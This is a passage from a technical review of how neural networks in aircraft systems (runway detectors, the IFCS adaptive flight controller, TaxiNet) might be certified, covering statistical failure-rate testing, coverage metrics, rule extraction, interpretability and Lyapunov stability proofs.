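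He argued that regulators should accept a small statistical uncertainty because the model behind any reference function is itself only approximately right. This argument is persuasive for a fuel tank if the model's errors are small and well understood, but less persuasive for simulated images. Even a change of simulator can spoil a detector's results, as happened with the X-Plane images in LARD 2.0, so the difference between simulated and real images may change the failure rate by far more than one in a billion. Billions of simulated tests would measure performance in the simulator very precisely but would not measure that difference.

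### Frames from the same landing

The formula also requires independent tests, and successive video frames are not independent. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres in about 82 seconds. A camera taking 30 frames a second records roughly 2,450 images in that time, so 3,000 frames amount to little more than one landing. The aircraft moves only 2.3 metres between frames, so a network that handles one frame correctly will probably handle the next. If worn runway markings cause an error, the network may repeat it throughout the approach.

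Counting whole approaches is more realistic. Balduzzi and colleagues flew 18 approaches in Florida, and the system temporarily stopped providing guidance on two of them. Even 18 flawless approaches would have ruled out only failure rates above about 15% per approach, at 95% confidence.

Zakrzewski saw the same difficulty when he converted a limit per flight hour into a limit per calculation. A network that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 calculations an hour. If any single error can cause a system failure, a limit of one failure in a billion hours allows an error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per calculation. His application gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic mistake. Demonstrating the 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ rate would take about 10¹⁴ tests without an error.

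Suppose that the rest of the system filters out brief errors, so that only three in a row cause a failure. If errors were independent, an error rate of about one in 33,000 calculations would be acceptable, and 100,000 tests would be enough, a billionfold reduction. Zakrzewski did not assume independence, because an input that causes an error is likely to be followed by a similar one.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that uses cameras on an aircraft's nose and both wings to keep it on the runway centreline after touchdown. If three networks each failed independently once in 1,000 images, all three would fail together once in a billion. But the cameras would film the same painted line in the same rain, so the failures may not be independent.

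### Splitting the data by runway

Images from different landings can show the same runway. If engineers split the images at random between training and testing, nearly identical views end up in both sets, and the test provides little evidence of how the network will perform on new runways. Keeping all images of a runway in one set avoids this. Balduzzi and colleagues included runways in their validation data that were absent from the training data, and these runways accounted for most of the systematic error they found in the validation data.

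The split also shows how few independent examples there may be. Survey statisticians use a standard formula for samples that come in groups:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of images, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The LARD 2.0 test set has roughly 55,000 images from 130 airports, or about 423 per airport. These images are equivalent to about 1,270 independent images if ρ is only 0.1, and to 130 if ρ is 1. With ρ at 1, a test without any failures could rule out only failure rates above 2.3%.

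No dataset can contain three billion independent runways. But a landing system serves a limited list of airports, so engineers could test it at every one instead of treating the runway as a random choice. They would still have to sample the light, weather, season and state of the markings at each airport. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so recording three billion landings would take the whole industry about 75 years.

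### An unknown operating distribution

Zakrzewski's result applies only to the distribution from which engineers draw their tests. He acknowledged that choosing this distribution might look like a weakness, but replied that every reliability calculation for aircraft certification needs a similar assumption. Engineers can base the distribution for a fuel gauge on records of attitude, temperature and fuel level, but for a camera they need to know how often every relevant kind of scene occurs, including kinds nobody has thought to list.

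If some condition is up to ten times as common in service as in the tests, the true failure rate can be up to ten times the tested one. If a condition is missing from the tests, the tests put no limit on the failure rate under that condition. Suppose that a network always fails when low sun reflects off a wet runway, and that this reflection occurs on one landing in 1,000. No sample of dry landings, however large, will show the fault.

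Balduzzi and colleagues found such gaps in their training and validation data, which had too few images in poor weather and none of desert surroundings or runways wider than 50 metres. When they divided three measures of the aircraft's position into ten ranges each, about 70% of the 1,000 combinations contained data. Most of the empty combinations were situations too dangerous to fly just to collect images.

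Cima and colleagues call it essential to check that operational inputs fit the distribution engineers identified during development. This check has to continue in service because the distribution also changes after approval, as airports repaint runways and camera lenses age.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes making sampled failure rates part of AI regulation. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate and define the conditions in which it applies. The developer would have to show by sampling that the system met the limit. The tests don't require access to the network's weights, so an outside body could repeat them.

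The main tool, RoMA, takes one correctly classified image and makes many randomly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these values follow a normal curve, or do so after a standard transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the network's confidence in a wrong answer would be too high. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

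Levy and Perl cite a comparison on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which are small enough for an exact count. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That agreement is good for ordinary failure rates, but an error of even 0.1 percentage points is a million times larger than a failure-rate limit of one in a billion.

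The proposal's example is a car's emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. The limit is divided among camera glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, with each weighted by how often it occurs. The example has no measured results. gRoMA calculates its margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which behaves like the general formula in the table above. At 99% confidence, a margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take a computer about 73,000 years to check at a million images a second. The zero-failure formula would require 4.6 billion images.

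The normal curve lets RoMA estimate rare failures from far fewer altered copies of each image, but only if the curve is accurate at its extremes. Levy and Perl accept that the values sometimes do not fit the curve, and that random changes can miss a small but catastrophic group of failures. They also exclude conditions outside the agreed domain. Like the local robustness proofs, gRoMA starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. If a braking system misses 3% of pedestrians in unaltered images, its gRoMA score does not count those misses.

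### Searching for rare failures

Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests needed by concentrating them on conditions in which failure is more likely. Engineers draw inputs from a distribution Q that favours difficult conditions and give each failing input x the weight P(x)/Q(x), where P is the distribution of inputs in service. The sum of these weights, divided by the number of tests, estimates the failure rate in service.

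Suppose one landing in 1,000 has low sun and a wet runway. If 3,000 independent tests in that condition produce no failures, the failure rate within it is below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, so the condition adds at most one in a million to the overall rate. An ordinary random sample would need about three million landings to include as many examples. This reduction in testing depends on knowing how common the condition is. If it actually occurs on one landing in 100, it could add ten times as much to the overall rate.

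Another technique, multilevel splitting, searches for a rare failure in stages. Engineers run a simulator, keep the runs with the largest errors, and start new runs from slight variations of those. If one run in ten reaches each successive level of error, the probability of reaching the ninth level is one in a billion. With 1,000 runs per level, the search takes about 9,000 runs. It works when errors grow gradually, because the runs kept at each stage then lead toward the failure. But a runway detector might locate the runway almost perfectly until a parallel road comes into view and then switch to the road. The errors in earlier runs would not lead the search toward that failure.

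## Inspecting the network: code tests, sensitivity, coverage and extracted rules

Engineers can also look inside a network for the cause of a fault, such as a sudden switch from the runway to a parallel road. To do so, they have to separate the program that runs the network from the network's weights. They can check the program like any other software, but Hains and colleagues point out that checks on a program's control flow do not test the weights.

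### Testing the program

Engineers had traditionally treated a neural network as a black box. According to Mackall and colleagues, NASA researchers divided the code into modules to run white-box tests, in which testers choose inputs to exercise the code's internal workings. These tests follow every path through the code, check the data passed between modules bit by bit, and measure the size and running time of critical parts.

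All of this applies to a deep network. An engineer can give a convolutional layer a tiny image and compare the layer's output with a hand calculation. Similar tests catch a program that swaps the red and blue channels or shifts the image by half a pixel when resizing it. On the LARD 2.0 images, half a pixel covers about 3.5 metres at a distance of 6 kilometres.

Timing tests also apply to deep perception networks. The F-15 network had to run about 40 times a second, which left 25 milliseconds per calculation. The NASA guide requires adequate performance in the worst case, or at least a gradual decline when the computer is overloaded. It also warns that a library function can take longer for some inputs than for others, as it shows for the sine function. A layer of ReLUs normally does the same arithmetic for every image, which makes its timing easier to predict. But many detectors finish by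 discarding overlapping boxes, which takes longer when there are more boxes.

Deep networks usually run on accelerators, chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. These chips can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and because of rounding, the order can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The same weights and image can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two runs unless engineers fix the order, which may slow the chip down. Running times also vary when programs share memory or the chip slows down to avoid overheating.

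Optimising compilers cause a different problem, because they rewrite the network to make it faster. They may merge layers or replace 32-bit weights with 8-bit ones. If 255 equal steps cover the range from −1 to 1, each step is about 0.0078, and a weight of 0.003 becomes 0. NASA's check that loading leaves the weights unaltered is still necessary. A checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, can do this, but it shows only that the aircraft holds the compiled file. Engineers must separately compare the compiled network with the trained one and repeat the accuracy tests on the flight hardware. Zhang and Li reviewed 83 papers and found little work on repeatability and no paper that focused on defining the test configuration precisely.

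### Slopes between training points

With the program checked, engineers can turn to the function that the weights define. Mackall and colleagues measure its sensitivity, the change in an output divided by the change in an input. For very small changes this is the first derivative, or slope. In a network with one hidden layer of hyperbolic tangent neurons, the slope with respect to input j is

∂y/∂xⱼ = Σ oₖwₖⱼ(1 − tanh² zₖ),

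where zₖ is the weighted sum in hidden neuron k, wₖⱼ is its weight for input j, and oₖ is its output weight. The second derivative gives the rate at which the slope itself changes.

Engineers have to calculate these slopes between the training points as well as at them. For example, the function y = tanh(10x) has a slope of only about 0.002 at training points −0.5 and 0.5, so the curve looks flat. Halfway between them the slope is 10, and the output jumps from almost −1 to almost 1. Mackall and colleagues also recommend looking for such jumps along the whole boundary of the flight envelope, not only at its corners and midpoints.

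The guide gives an example of a network with two inputs and eight hidden neurons, trained on 656 points from a surface with two smooth areas and a steep band between them. Such a band might appear near the speed of sound. A plot of the slopes showed that the band needed close examination. The true function is also steep there, so the steep slope is correct, and engineers need the reference function to distinguish slopes like this from errors.

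The guide also suggests using fewer test points where the slope is low, on the assumption that the function has no abrupt changes. The tanh example shows how that assumption could fail. Zakrzewski's grid method does not need it, because it calculates a limit on the slope from the weights.

The guide's condition number describes training, although it is easy to confuse with sensitivity. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the training error near its minimum. If the error is 50w₁² + 0.5w₂², the curvatures are 100 and 1, so the condition number is 100. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 then moves w₁ to its best value in one step but moves w₂ only 1% of the way. A large condition number therefore means training may oscillate or stall.

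The full calculation needs a matrix with one row and one column per weight. This matrix has 19,881 entries for a network with 141 weights and 625 trillion for one with 25 million. Engineers can estimate the largest and smallest curvatures without storing the matrix. But large networks usually have many directions with almost no curvature, so the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is enormous even when training has gone well. A network with a good condition number can also still respond abruptly to its inputs.

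### Slopes of an image and saliency maps

For a 224 × 224 colour image, each output has 150,528 first derivatives (slopes), one per pixel value. Software can calculate all the slopes for one output in a single backward pass through the network, as it does during training.

The guide's measure of overall sensitivity, the largest slope in the network, does not work for images. With five inputs, changing all of them by the same small amount has at most five times the effect of changing the most sensitive one. Suppose instead that every slope in an image is only 0.001 in size. Changing each pixel value by one brightness step, about 0.0039, in whichever direction raises the output increases it by

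150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0039 ≈ 0.59.

No single slope looks dangerous, but together they are enough for an adversarial example.

A saliency map shows the slopes as a picture, with the most influential pixels brightest. For a network that locates runway corners, it shows which pixels, if changed, would move a predicted corner. This helps engineers find faults. If the brightest pixels lie on a parallel road or on a caption in the video frame, they know what to remove or vary in the next test.

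A map that highlights the runway is much weaker evidence that the network works properly. It does not show whether the network uses the markings, the colour of the tarmac or the contrast with the grass, and it applies to only one image. It can also omit an important input. In the tanh example, the slope at x = 0.5 is almost zero, yet setting x to 0 would lower the output from about 1 to 0.

Some popular methods also modify the slopes to make the picture clearer, and the resulting map may depend little on what the network learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and others replaced trained weights with random ones and found that some of these methods still produced nearly the same maps, although maps of the plain slopes did change. A runway has sharp edges, so a method that mainly traces edges will outline it whatever the network does. Engineers can check a map by covering the highlighted pixels and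 measuring how much the output changes, although the covered image may be unlike anything in the training data.

### What coverage shows in ordinary software

Avionics engineers also look for faults inside a program. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in commercial aircraft, they write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests have run, known as structural coverage. Code that no test has run points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function nobody asked for, which might do something unintended in flight.

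The standard requires more thorough test coverage as the consequences of a failure become more serious. Statement coverage requires tests to run every statement. Decision coverage also requires them to make every decision both true and false. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the standard adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires engineers to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Suppose a program permits reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Three tests meet MC/DC: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels on the ground, and one with only the lever pulled.

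These measures find almost nothing in a neural network, as the two-neuron absolute-value network from *Reluplex* shows:

y₁ = max(0, x), y₂ = max(0, −x), output = y₁ + y₂.

The program calculates each neuron's sum z, outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and adds the results. With x = 3, the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. That single test runs every line and takes both branches of the decision. It even satisfies MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition.

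Now suppose that the output weight for y₂ is mistakenly set to −1 instead of 1, so the program subtracts y₂. The test still gives the correct answer, 3, but for x = −3 the network wrongly returns −3. Complete code coverage does not reveal the fault, because the fault is in a weight.

Hains and colleagues describe a 2014 comparison of safety standards that suggested other ways to look for unintended functions. Engineers could formally verify the specification, have two teams write it independently, or do more exploratory testing. The first two need a full specification, and NASA's coefficient network came much closer to having one than a runway detector does.

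### Covering neurons instead of lines

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. In the absolute-value network, x = 3 covers one of the two neurons. Adding x = −3 covers the other and exposes the wrong weight.

*DeepXplore* also generates tests. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), it runs several networks side by side and searches for inputs that activate new neurons and make the networks disagree. Comparing the networks with each other removes the need for a reference function, but it cannot reveal a mistake that they all share.

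The threshold greatly affects measured coverage. In *DeepXplore*, a full set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and reports finding further faulty behaviour after coverage had reached 100%. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) counts a neuron as covered once its sum is positive, which is much easier than exceeding the 0.75 threshold that *DeepXplore* used when comparing neuron coverage with line coverage.

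*DeepGauge* (2018) points out that neurons differ widely in the values they produce, so one threshold cannot suit them all. It divides each neuron's normal range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Other measures count the neurons whose values go outside that range.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* adapts MC/DC by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. One version, sign-sign coverage, requires a pair of tests for every connection between the two layers. From one test to the other, the earlier neuron must switch between active and inactive while no other neuron in its layer does, and the later neuron must also switch.

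The reverse thrust rule shows what this adds. Let a and b be 1 if the wheels are on the ground and the lever is pulled, and −1 otherwise. The network is

y₁ = max(0, a), y₂ = max(0, b), output = max(0, y₁ + y₂ − 1),

and it permits reverse thrust if the output is positive. A test with both conditions true activates all three neurons, so neuron coverage is already 100%. If the weight on y₁ is 2 by mistake, the test still gives the right answer. Sign-sign coverage makes engineers release the lever as well, and the faulty network then outputs 2 − 1 = 1 and permits reverse thrust anyway.

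The work required grows quickly with network size. Two successive layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million connections to cover. One test may also switch hundreds of neurons at once, which can make it difficult to find a pair of images that isolates one of them.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The experiments have mostly been discouraging. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults that test sets found. It used 210 configurations, combining six network-dataset pairs, seven coverage measures and five test set sizes, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection.

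Sign-sign coverage did no better in a small experiment in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), which left the measure out of its main study because it required too much computation. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 small photographs each, the correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. The experiment used only one network and one attack method, and adversarial images are a poor substitute for the faults that weather or worn markings might cause.

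Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier comparison of two ways to generate tests in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They also found that searching for higher coverage was less effective than following the gradient of the network's error. However, retraining the network on examples from the gradient method did not fix the faults that the coverage search had found. A coverage search may therefore still be worth running to find different faults.

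Newer measures also have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading measure from 2023 that is based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. If two tests make a neuron output 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so coverage falls even though more tests have been run. The measure's developers had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42% in the experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so engineers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

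These results arise partly because a test can reach a fault without revealing it. Stefani and colleagues refer to an older model of software testing in which the fault must also disturb the program's state, and that disturbance must reach the output. Activating a neuron meets only the first condition, reaching the fault.

High coverage may also mean only that the test set shares the training set's biases, as *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues. If no training image showed low sun on a wet runway, the network may have no neuron that responds to it, so no uncovered neuron would reveal the gap. Coverage of ordinary code cannot find a missing function either, but engineers can compare that code with its requirements. They can also read a line that no test has run and decide whether it belongs there, whereas for an uncovered neuron they have only a list of weights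 to read.

### Rules from the IFCS network

One response is to translate the weights into rules people can read. Darrah, Taylor and Skias did this in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks Used in a Safety Critical Application* for the Dynamic Cell Structure, the online-learning network in the first IFCS design. The network suited this approach because it divides flight conditions into regions around stored points.

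Their algorithm works in four steps:

1. Train the network and record which stored point is nearest to each training input.
2. Group the inputs that share a nearest point.
3. In each group, find the lowest and highest value of every input and output.
4. Join these ranges into an if-then rule.

They trained five such networks on data from an F-15 simulator, with seven inputs and 26 outputs between them. One of the resulting rules says that if

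- the Mach number is between 0.739 and 0.774,
- the altitude is between 20,271 and 21,234 feet,
- the angle of attack is between 2.15° and 2.46°, and
- the sideslip angle is between −0.08° and 0.004°,

then the coefficient linking pitching moment to angle of attack is between 0.346 and 0.409.

Reviewers compared the rules with the project's software requirements and interface document. If a rule extends beyond the permitted range of an input, the network has formed a region outside the flight envelope. This could happen if engineers started the network with two points set to zero, since the permitted ranges of Mach number and altitude exclude zero. Reviewers could also compare neighbouring rules to see whether the coefficients changed smoothly. Darrah and colleagues describe these as faults the method could reveal, but do not report finding any in the flight software. Because the network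 keeps learning, each set of rules describes it at only one moment.

The extracted rules only approximated the network. Fuller and Wilson (2005), in *Comparing Neural Network Knowledge Extraction Methods*, distinguish the accuracy of extracted rules on new examples from their fidelity, or how closely they reproduce the network's answers. Darrah and colleagues measured fidelity on a standard set of 150 iris flowers, where the rules and the network agreed on 82% of the classifications. They had not yet decided how to measure it for the flight data.

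The disagreement comes from the shape of the regions. If two stored points lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the border between their regions is the slanting line x + y = 1, but a rule that sets a separate range for each input can describe only a rectangle. The published flight rules also leave gaps. A Mach number of 0.75 at 20,000 feet fits none of the three rules in the paper, although the network would still give an answer. A later geometric version of the method reproduced a trained network with 100% agreement. To follow the slanting borders, however, a rule has to combine several inputs in one inequality, and Darrah and colleagues had warned that such descriptions might be no easier to understand than the weights.

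### Concepts and features in vision networks

A reviewer could not make sense of a rule about pixels, such as "if pixel 40,112 is between 0.2 and 0.3", even if it described the network's behavior exactly. To extract useful rules, engineers first have to find quantities inside the network that correspond to something they can name.

In concept analysis, engineers first choose a concept, such as threshold markings. They collect images with and without the markings and find the direction in a layer's outputs that best separates the two groups. In 2018, Been Kim and others proposed measuring the slope of the network's output along that direction. NASA's sensitivity analysis does the same for a physical input instead of a concept. The method can mislead if the two groups differ in some other way. For example, if the markings are visible mainly in close-up images, the direction may represent distance.

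Feature analysis finds the directions first and interprets them afterwards. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* applies it to a vision transformer that locates runway corners in LARD 2.0 images. The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A Stanford University team used a fast version of the K-SVD algorithm, which some of its members had published in 2025, to find 512 directions, called atoms. A weighted sum of only eight atoms approximates the description of a patch.

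The team then sorted the atoms by how evenly they occurred in images from four sources. For each atom, the team divided the standard deviation of its four occurrence rates by their average. An atom present in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of patches scores 0.07, while one present in 30%, 2%, 1% and 1% scores about 1.5. The team called the half with the lower scores "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". In selected examples, the contentful atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and the stylistic ones to textures and rendering faults.

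To estimate how much the network relied on each atom, the team multiplied the atom's average strength by its weight in the final stage. Contentful atoms accounted for 81.7% of the total. The team also trained a second network without a pretrained backbone. Its figure was 79.8%, even though its median error on test images was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. The reliance figure therefore did not distinguish the better network from the worse one. The sorting can also go wrong if all four image sources share a feature such as clear skies, because an atom that responds to blue sky would then count as contentful.

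The fidelity of this explanation is harder to judge than that of the flight rules. The atoms reproduced more than 90% of the variation in a sample drawn mainly from the patches that mattered most to the prediction. The remaining variation could matter, since the team notes that an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. Engineers could rebuild each patch from its atoms, pass it to the final stage and measure how far the corners move. They could also remove one atom at a time to see which ones the prediction depends on, a test the team left for future work.

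## Stability proofs, simulators and the closed loop

Removing an atom and measuring how far the corners move would test the network on only one image at a time. In flight, each output changes the aircraft's motion and therefore the next sensor reading. The weights of the second IFCS generation also changed during flight, so engineers needed evidence that this cycle of sensing, learning and steering would remain stable. They used a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892.

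### A Lyapunov function for one error

A Lyapunov function V measures how far a system is from its desired state. It is zero at that state and positive everywhere else. If V always falls as the system moves, the system must approach the desired state. Engineers can show this without calculating any trajectories.

Suppose feedback reduces the error e in an aircraft's pitch rate according to de/dt = −2e. If V = ½e², then dV/dt = e × de/dt = −2e², which is negative unless e is zero, so the error shrinks towards zero from any starting value.

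Gusts and modelling mistakes add a disturbance d. If de/dt = −2e + d and d never exceeds 0.6 in size, then

dV/dt ≤ −|e|(2|e| − 0.6).

V is now guaranteed to fall only while the error is larger than 0.3 in magnitude. The error may never reach zero, but it moves towards the band from −0.3 to 0.3 and cannot leave that band once inside. Engineers call such an error bounded.

Learning adds a second unknown. Suppose that damage adds a constant c to the motion and that a network with one weight w tries to cancel it, so that de/dt = −2e + c + w. The correct weight is −c, which nobody knows. Engineers therefore include the weight's own error in V:

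V = ½e² + (w + c)²/(2G),

where G is the learning rate. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −2e² + (w + c)(e + (1/G) dw/dt).

The rule dw/dt = −Ge makes the last bracket zero, leaving only −2e². The learning rule thus comes from the proof, and using it does not require knowing c.

### The update law and its assumptions

The second IFCS generation used a larger version of this rule:

dW/dt = −G(ZB + L|Z|W).

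As before, W is the network's weights and B is its list of inputs. Z is the learning signal, a weighted sum of the tracking error, its integral over time and its rate of change. The software applied the rule 80 times a second.

The term with L pulls every weight towards zero whenever there is an error. Without it, a persistent disturbance could make a weight grow indefinitely. In the one-weight example with c = 2, L = 0.1 and a disturbance of up to 0.6, V falls whenever the error exceeds 0.35, or whenever the weight is outside the range −3.65 to 1.65 and the error is not zero. This keeps both the error and the weight bounded, but the guaranteed limit on the error is larger than 0.35 because V can still rise when both are within those ranges. The limit is about 1.2 for G = 10 and 0.5 for G = 100, so in theory faster learning looks better.

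Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, credit the IFCS proof to work by Rysdyk and Calise from 1998. It guarantees that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. Proofs of this type usually need several assumptions:

- Some fixed set of weights would cancel the modelling error to within a finite amount.
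- The pilot's commands stay within limits.
- The control surfaces still push in the expected direction and have enough travel left.
- The loop has no significant delay that the model omits.

The F-15 did not fully meet these assumptions. Burken and colleagues report a delay of four to five computing cycles, or 50 to 62 milliseconds, between the network and the flight computer. Engineers had also put fixed limits on the weights and added dead zones, ranges of small errors within which learning stopped.

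Burken and Larson (2009) state in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* that the project tried to prove stability with Lyapunov methods but that the attempt "was not conclusive". The network also ran on a computer with no duplicate, so the team had to assume that its output could jump to an extreme value at any time. A stability proof for the update law would not cover a computer failure. The team based its safety case on limiting the network's commands, and the limiter disconnected the network 14 times.

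### Monitoring whether learning settles

The Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS), the online-learning network of the first IFCS generation, needed a separate analysis because it learns by moving a set of stored points. In *Lyapunov Stability Analysis of the Quantization Error for DCS Neural Networks*, Yerramalla, Cukic and Fuller (2003) analysed its quantisation error, the distance between the inputs and the stored points that represent them. A companion paper, *Lyapunov Analysis of Neural Network Stability in an Adaptive Flight Control System* (2003), applied the approach to flight control.

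Nobody can list in advance the data a damaged aircraft will produce, so the group also worked on monitoring the network during operation. *A validation approach for neural network-based online adaptive systems* (Yerramalla, Fuller and Cukic, 2006) develops this idea. If the data stop changing but a measure such as the quantisation error keeps growing, something is wrong with the learning.

Yerramalla's 2005 dissertation, *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, added a way to predict how many learning cycles the network needs to return to a stable state after a disturbance of a given size. In a simple case, suppose a stored point is 1 unit from the new data and each cycle removes 10% of the remaining distance. The distance then falls below 0.05 units after 29 cycles. A disturbance twice as large, which puts the point 2 units away, takes 36 cycles. If the network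 takes much longer than predicted, engineers have a reason to distrust it.

Such a monitor checks only whether learning settles. A network that learns from a faulty sensor can settle quickly on the wrong values.

### What happened in flight

Flight tests of the second generation began in early 2006. To imitate damage to the airframe, the team applied a multiplier to the canards' normal response to angle of attack. A multiplier of −1 moved the canards by the same amount in the opposite direction, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch.

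Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured how close the aircraft came to instability. The gain margin is how far the strength of the feedback can fall before control is lost. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate, in degrees of a full 360° cycle. Designers commonly ask for about 45°. With Bosworth's gain margins converted from decibels, the results were:

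| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall in gain, network off | Network on | Phase margin, network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |

The network helped here, and one comment from the tests was that the aircraft seemed "much more predictable" with it on. But its weights did not settle, so Bosworth had to calculate the stability margins with the weights held at their average values. When the pilot repeated a manoeuvre at a multiplier of −1.5, the weights kept moving and one reached its fixed limit. The aircraft followed the desired response more closely, but the feedback grew stronger, which reduced the margin at high frequencies and could eventually have set the structure vibrating. The learning signal contained no measure of stability margin, so the network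 would have reacted only after oscillations began.

The results were worse when the team locked the left stabilator. With one side of the tail fixed, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and also rolls the aircraft. Pilots rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent to 10 for uncontrollable. According to Burken and colleagues, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without the network and 5 with it. One pilot gave a 4 without it and a 7 with it. The ratings were too few for a firm conclusion, but the recordings also showed pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections amplify the aircraft's motion.

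Burken and colleagues traced much of the problem to one of the network's inputs, the output of the conventional feedback loop. The software calculated this input and the learning signal from the same tracking error. If the input is 3e and the learning signal is e, their product is 3e², which is positive whether the aircraft is pitching too fast or too slowly. Errors in opposite directions therefore do not cancel, and the weight keeps growing in one direction. When the aircraft lagged behind the stick, the lag counted as error and the weight grew. The larger weight strengthened the feedback, which combined with the delay to cause oscillations. These produced more error and could continue after the pilot had stopped moving the stick.

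The design's 23 dead zones, spread across the three axes, made the problem worse. Engineers had set them using simulations of a healthy aircraft. With the stabilator locked, some blocked almost all of the learning signal, while others let nearly all of it through.

The team redesigned the network. It removed the troublesome input, used one dead zone per axis, gave the yaw network information about sideslip and made unused weights decay. It also reduced the learning rate during large commands, from G to

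G/(1 + BᵀRB),

where R is a table of scaling factors. If BᵀRB is 4, for instance, the network learns at a fifth of its normal speed.

In banking manoeuvres with the stabilator locked, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees a second without a neural network and about the same or worse with the original network. The redesigned network reduced it to 7 degrees a second. The average rating for precise formation flying improved to 3.

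These oscillations are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that errors and weights don't grow without limit. An error that swings between −14 and 14 degrees per second forever is bounded, and so is a weight stuck at its limit. To fly the aircraft, a pilot also needs the errors to be small enough and the response to be fast enough. The theorem also doesn't cover the pilot, whose reactions were part of the loop that oscillated.

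### What remains to prove when the weights are fixed

The IFCS proof has no direct counterpart for a runway detector, because the detector's weights do not change. A detector that processes each image separately also has no internal state that could drift over time.

The question returns once the network steers a vehicle. Let p be an aircraft's distance from the centreline, and let the camera network estimate it with an error ε. If steering reduces the estimated distance at a rate k, then

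dp/dt = −k(p + ε).

With V = ½p², V changes at the rate −kp² − kpε, which is negative whenever |p| > |ε|. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 1 metre, the aircraft ends up within about 1 metre of the line. This simplified model ignores heading and delay, but it shows that the stability proof takes only two lines once ε is bounded, and that the difficulty is in bounding ε for every image the camera might record.

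Researchers have also developed Lyapunov methods for fixed neural controllers. *Data driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) describes a prominent approach that replaces the activation functions with quadratic inequalities and uses an optimiser to search for a suitable Lyapunov function V. Such methods generally need an explicit model of the vehicle. Aircraft engineers usually have one, but for a camera-guided aircraft the model must also describe the image the camera produces at each position.

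### A learned camera model for taxiing

Boeing's experimental taxiing system has become a standard test case for this problem. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*). A controller uses these estimates to steer, and the aircraft's movement changes the next picture. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. Its average errors on Boeing's test images were 1.2 metres for distance and 7.9° for angle.

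Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, analysed a much smaller network for the same task. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.) The aircraft is a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres a second in the X-Plane simulator, and each image is a grey picture of only 8 × 16 pixels. The steering angle is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

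where p is the estimated distance in metres and θ the estimated heading error in degrees. An aircraft 2 metres to one side and pointing 5° further away therefore steers about 3.7° back towards the line.

The analysis has five steps:

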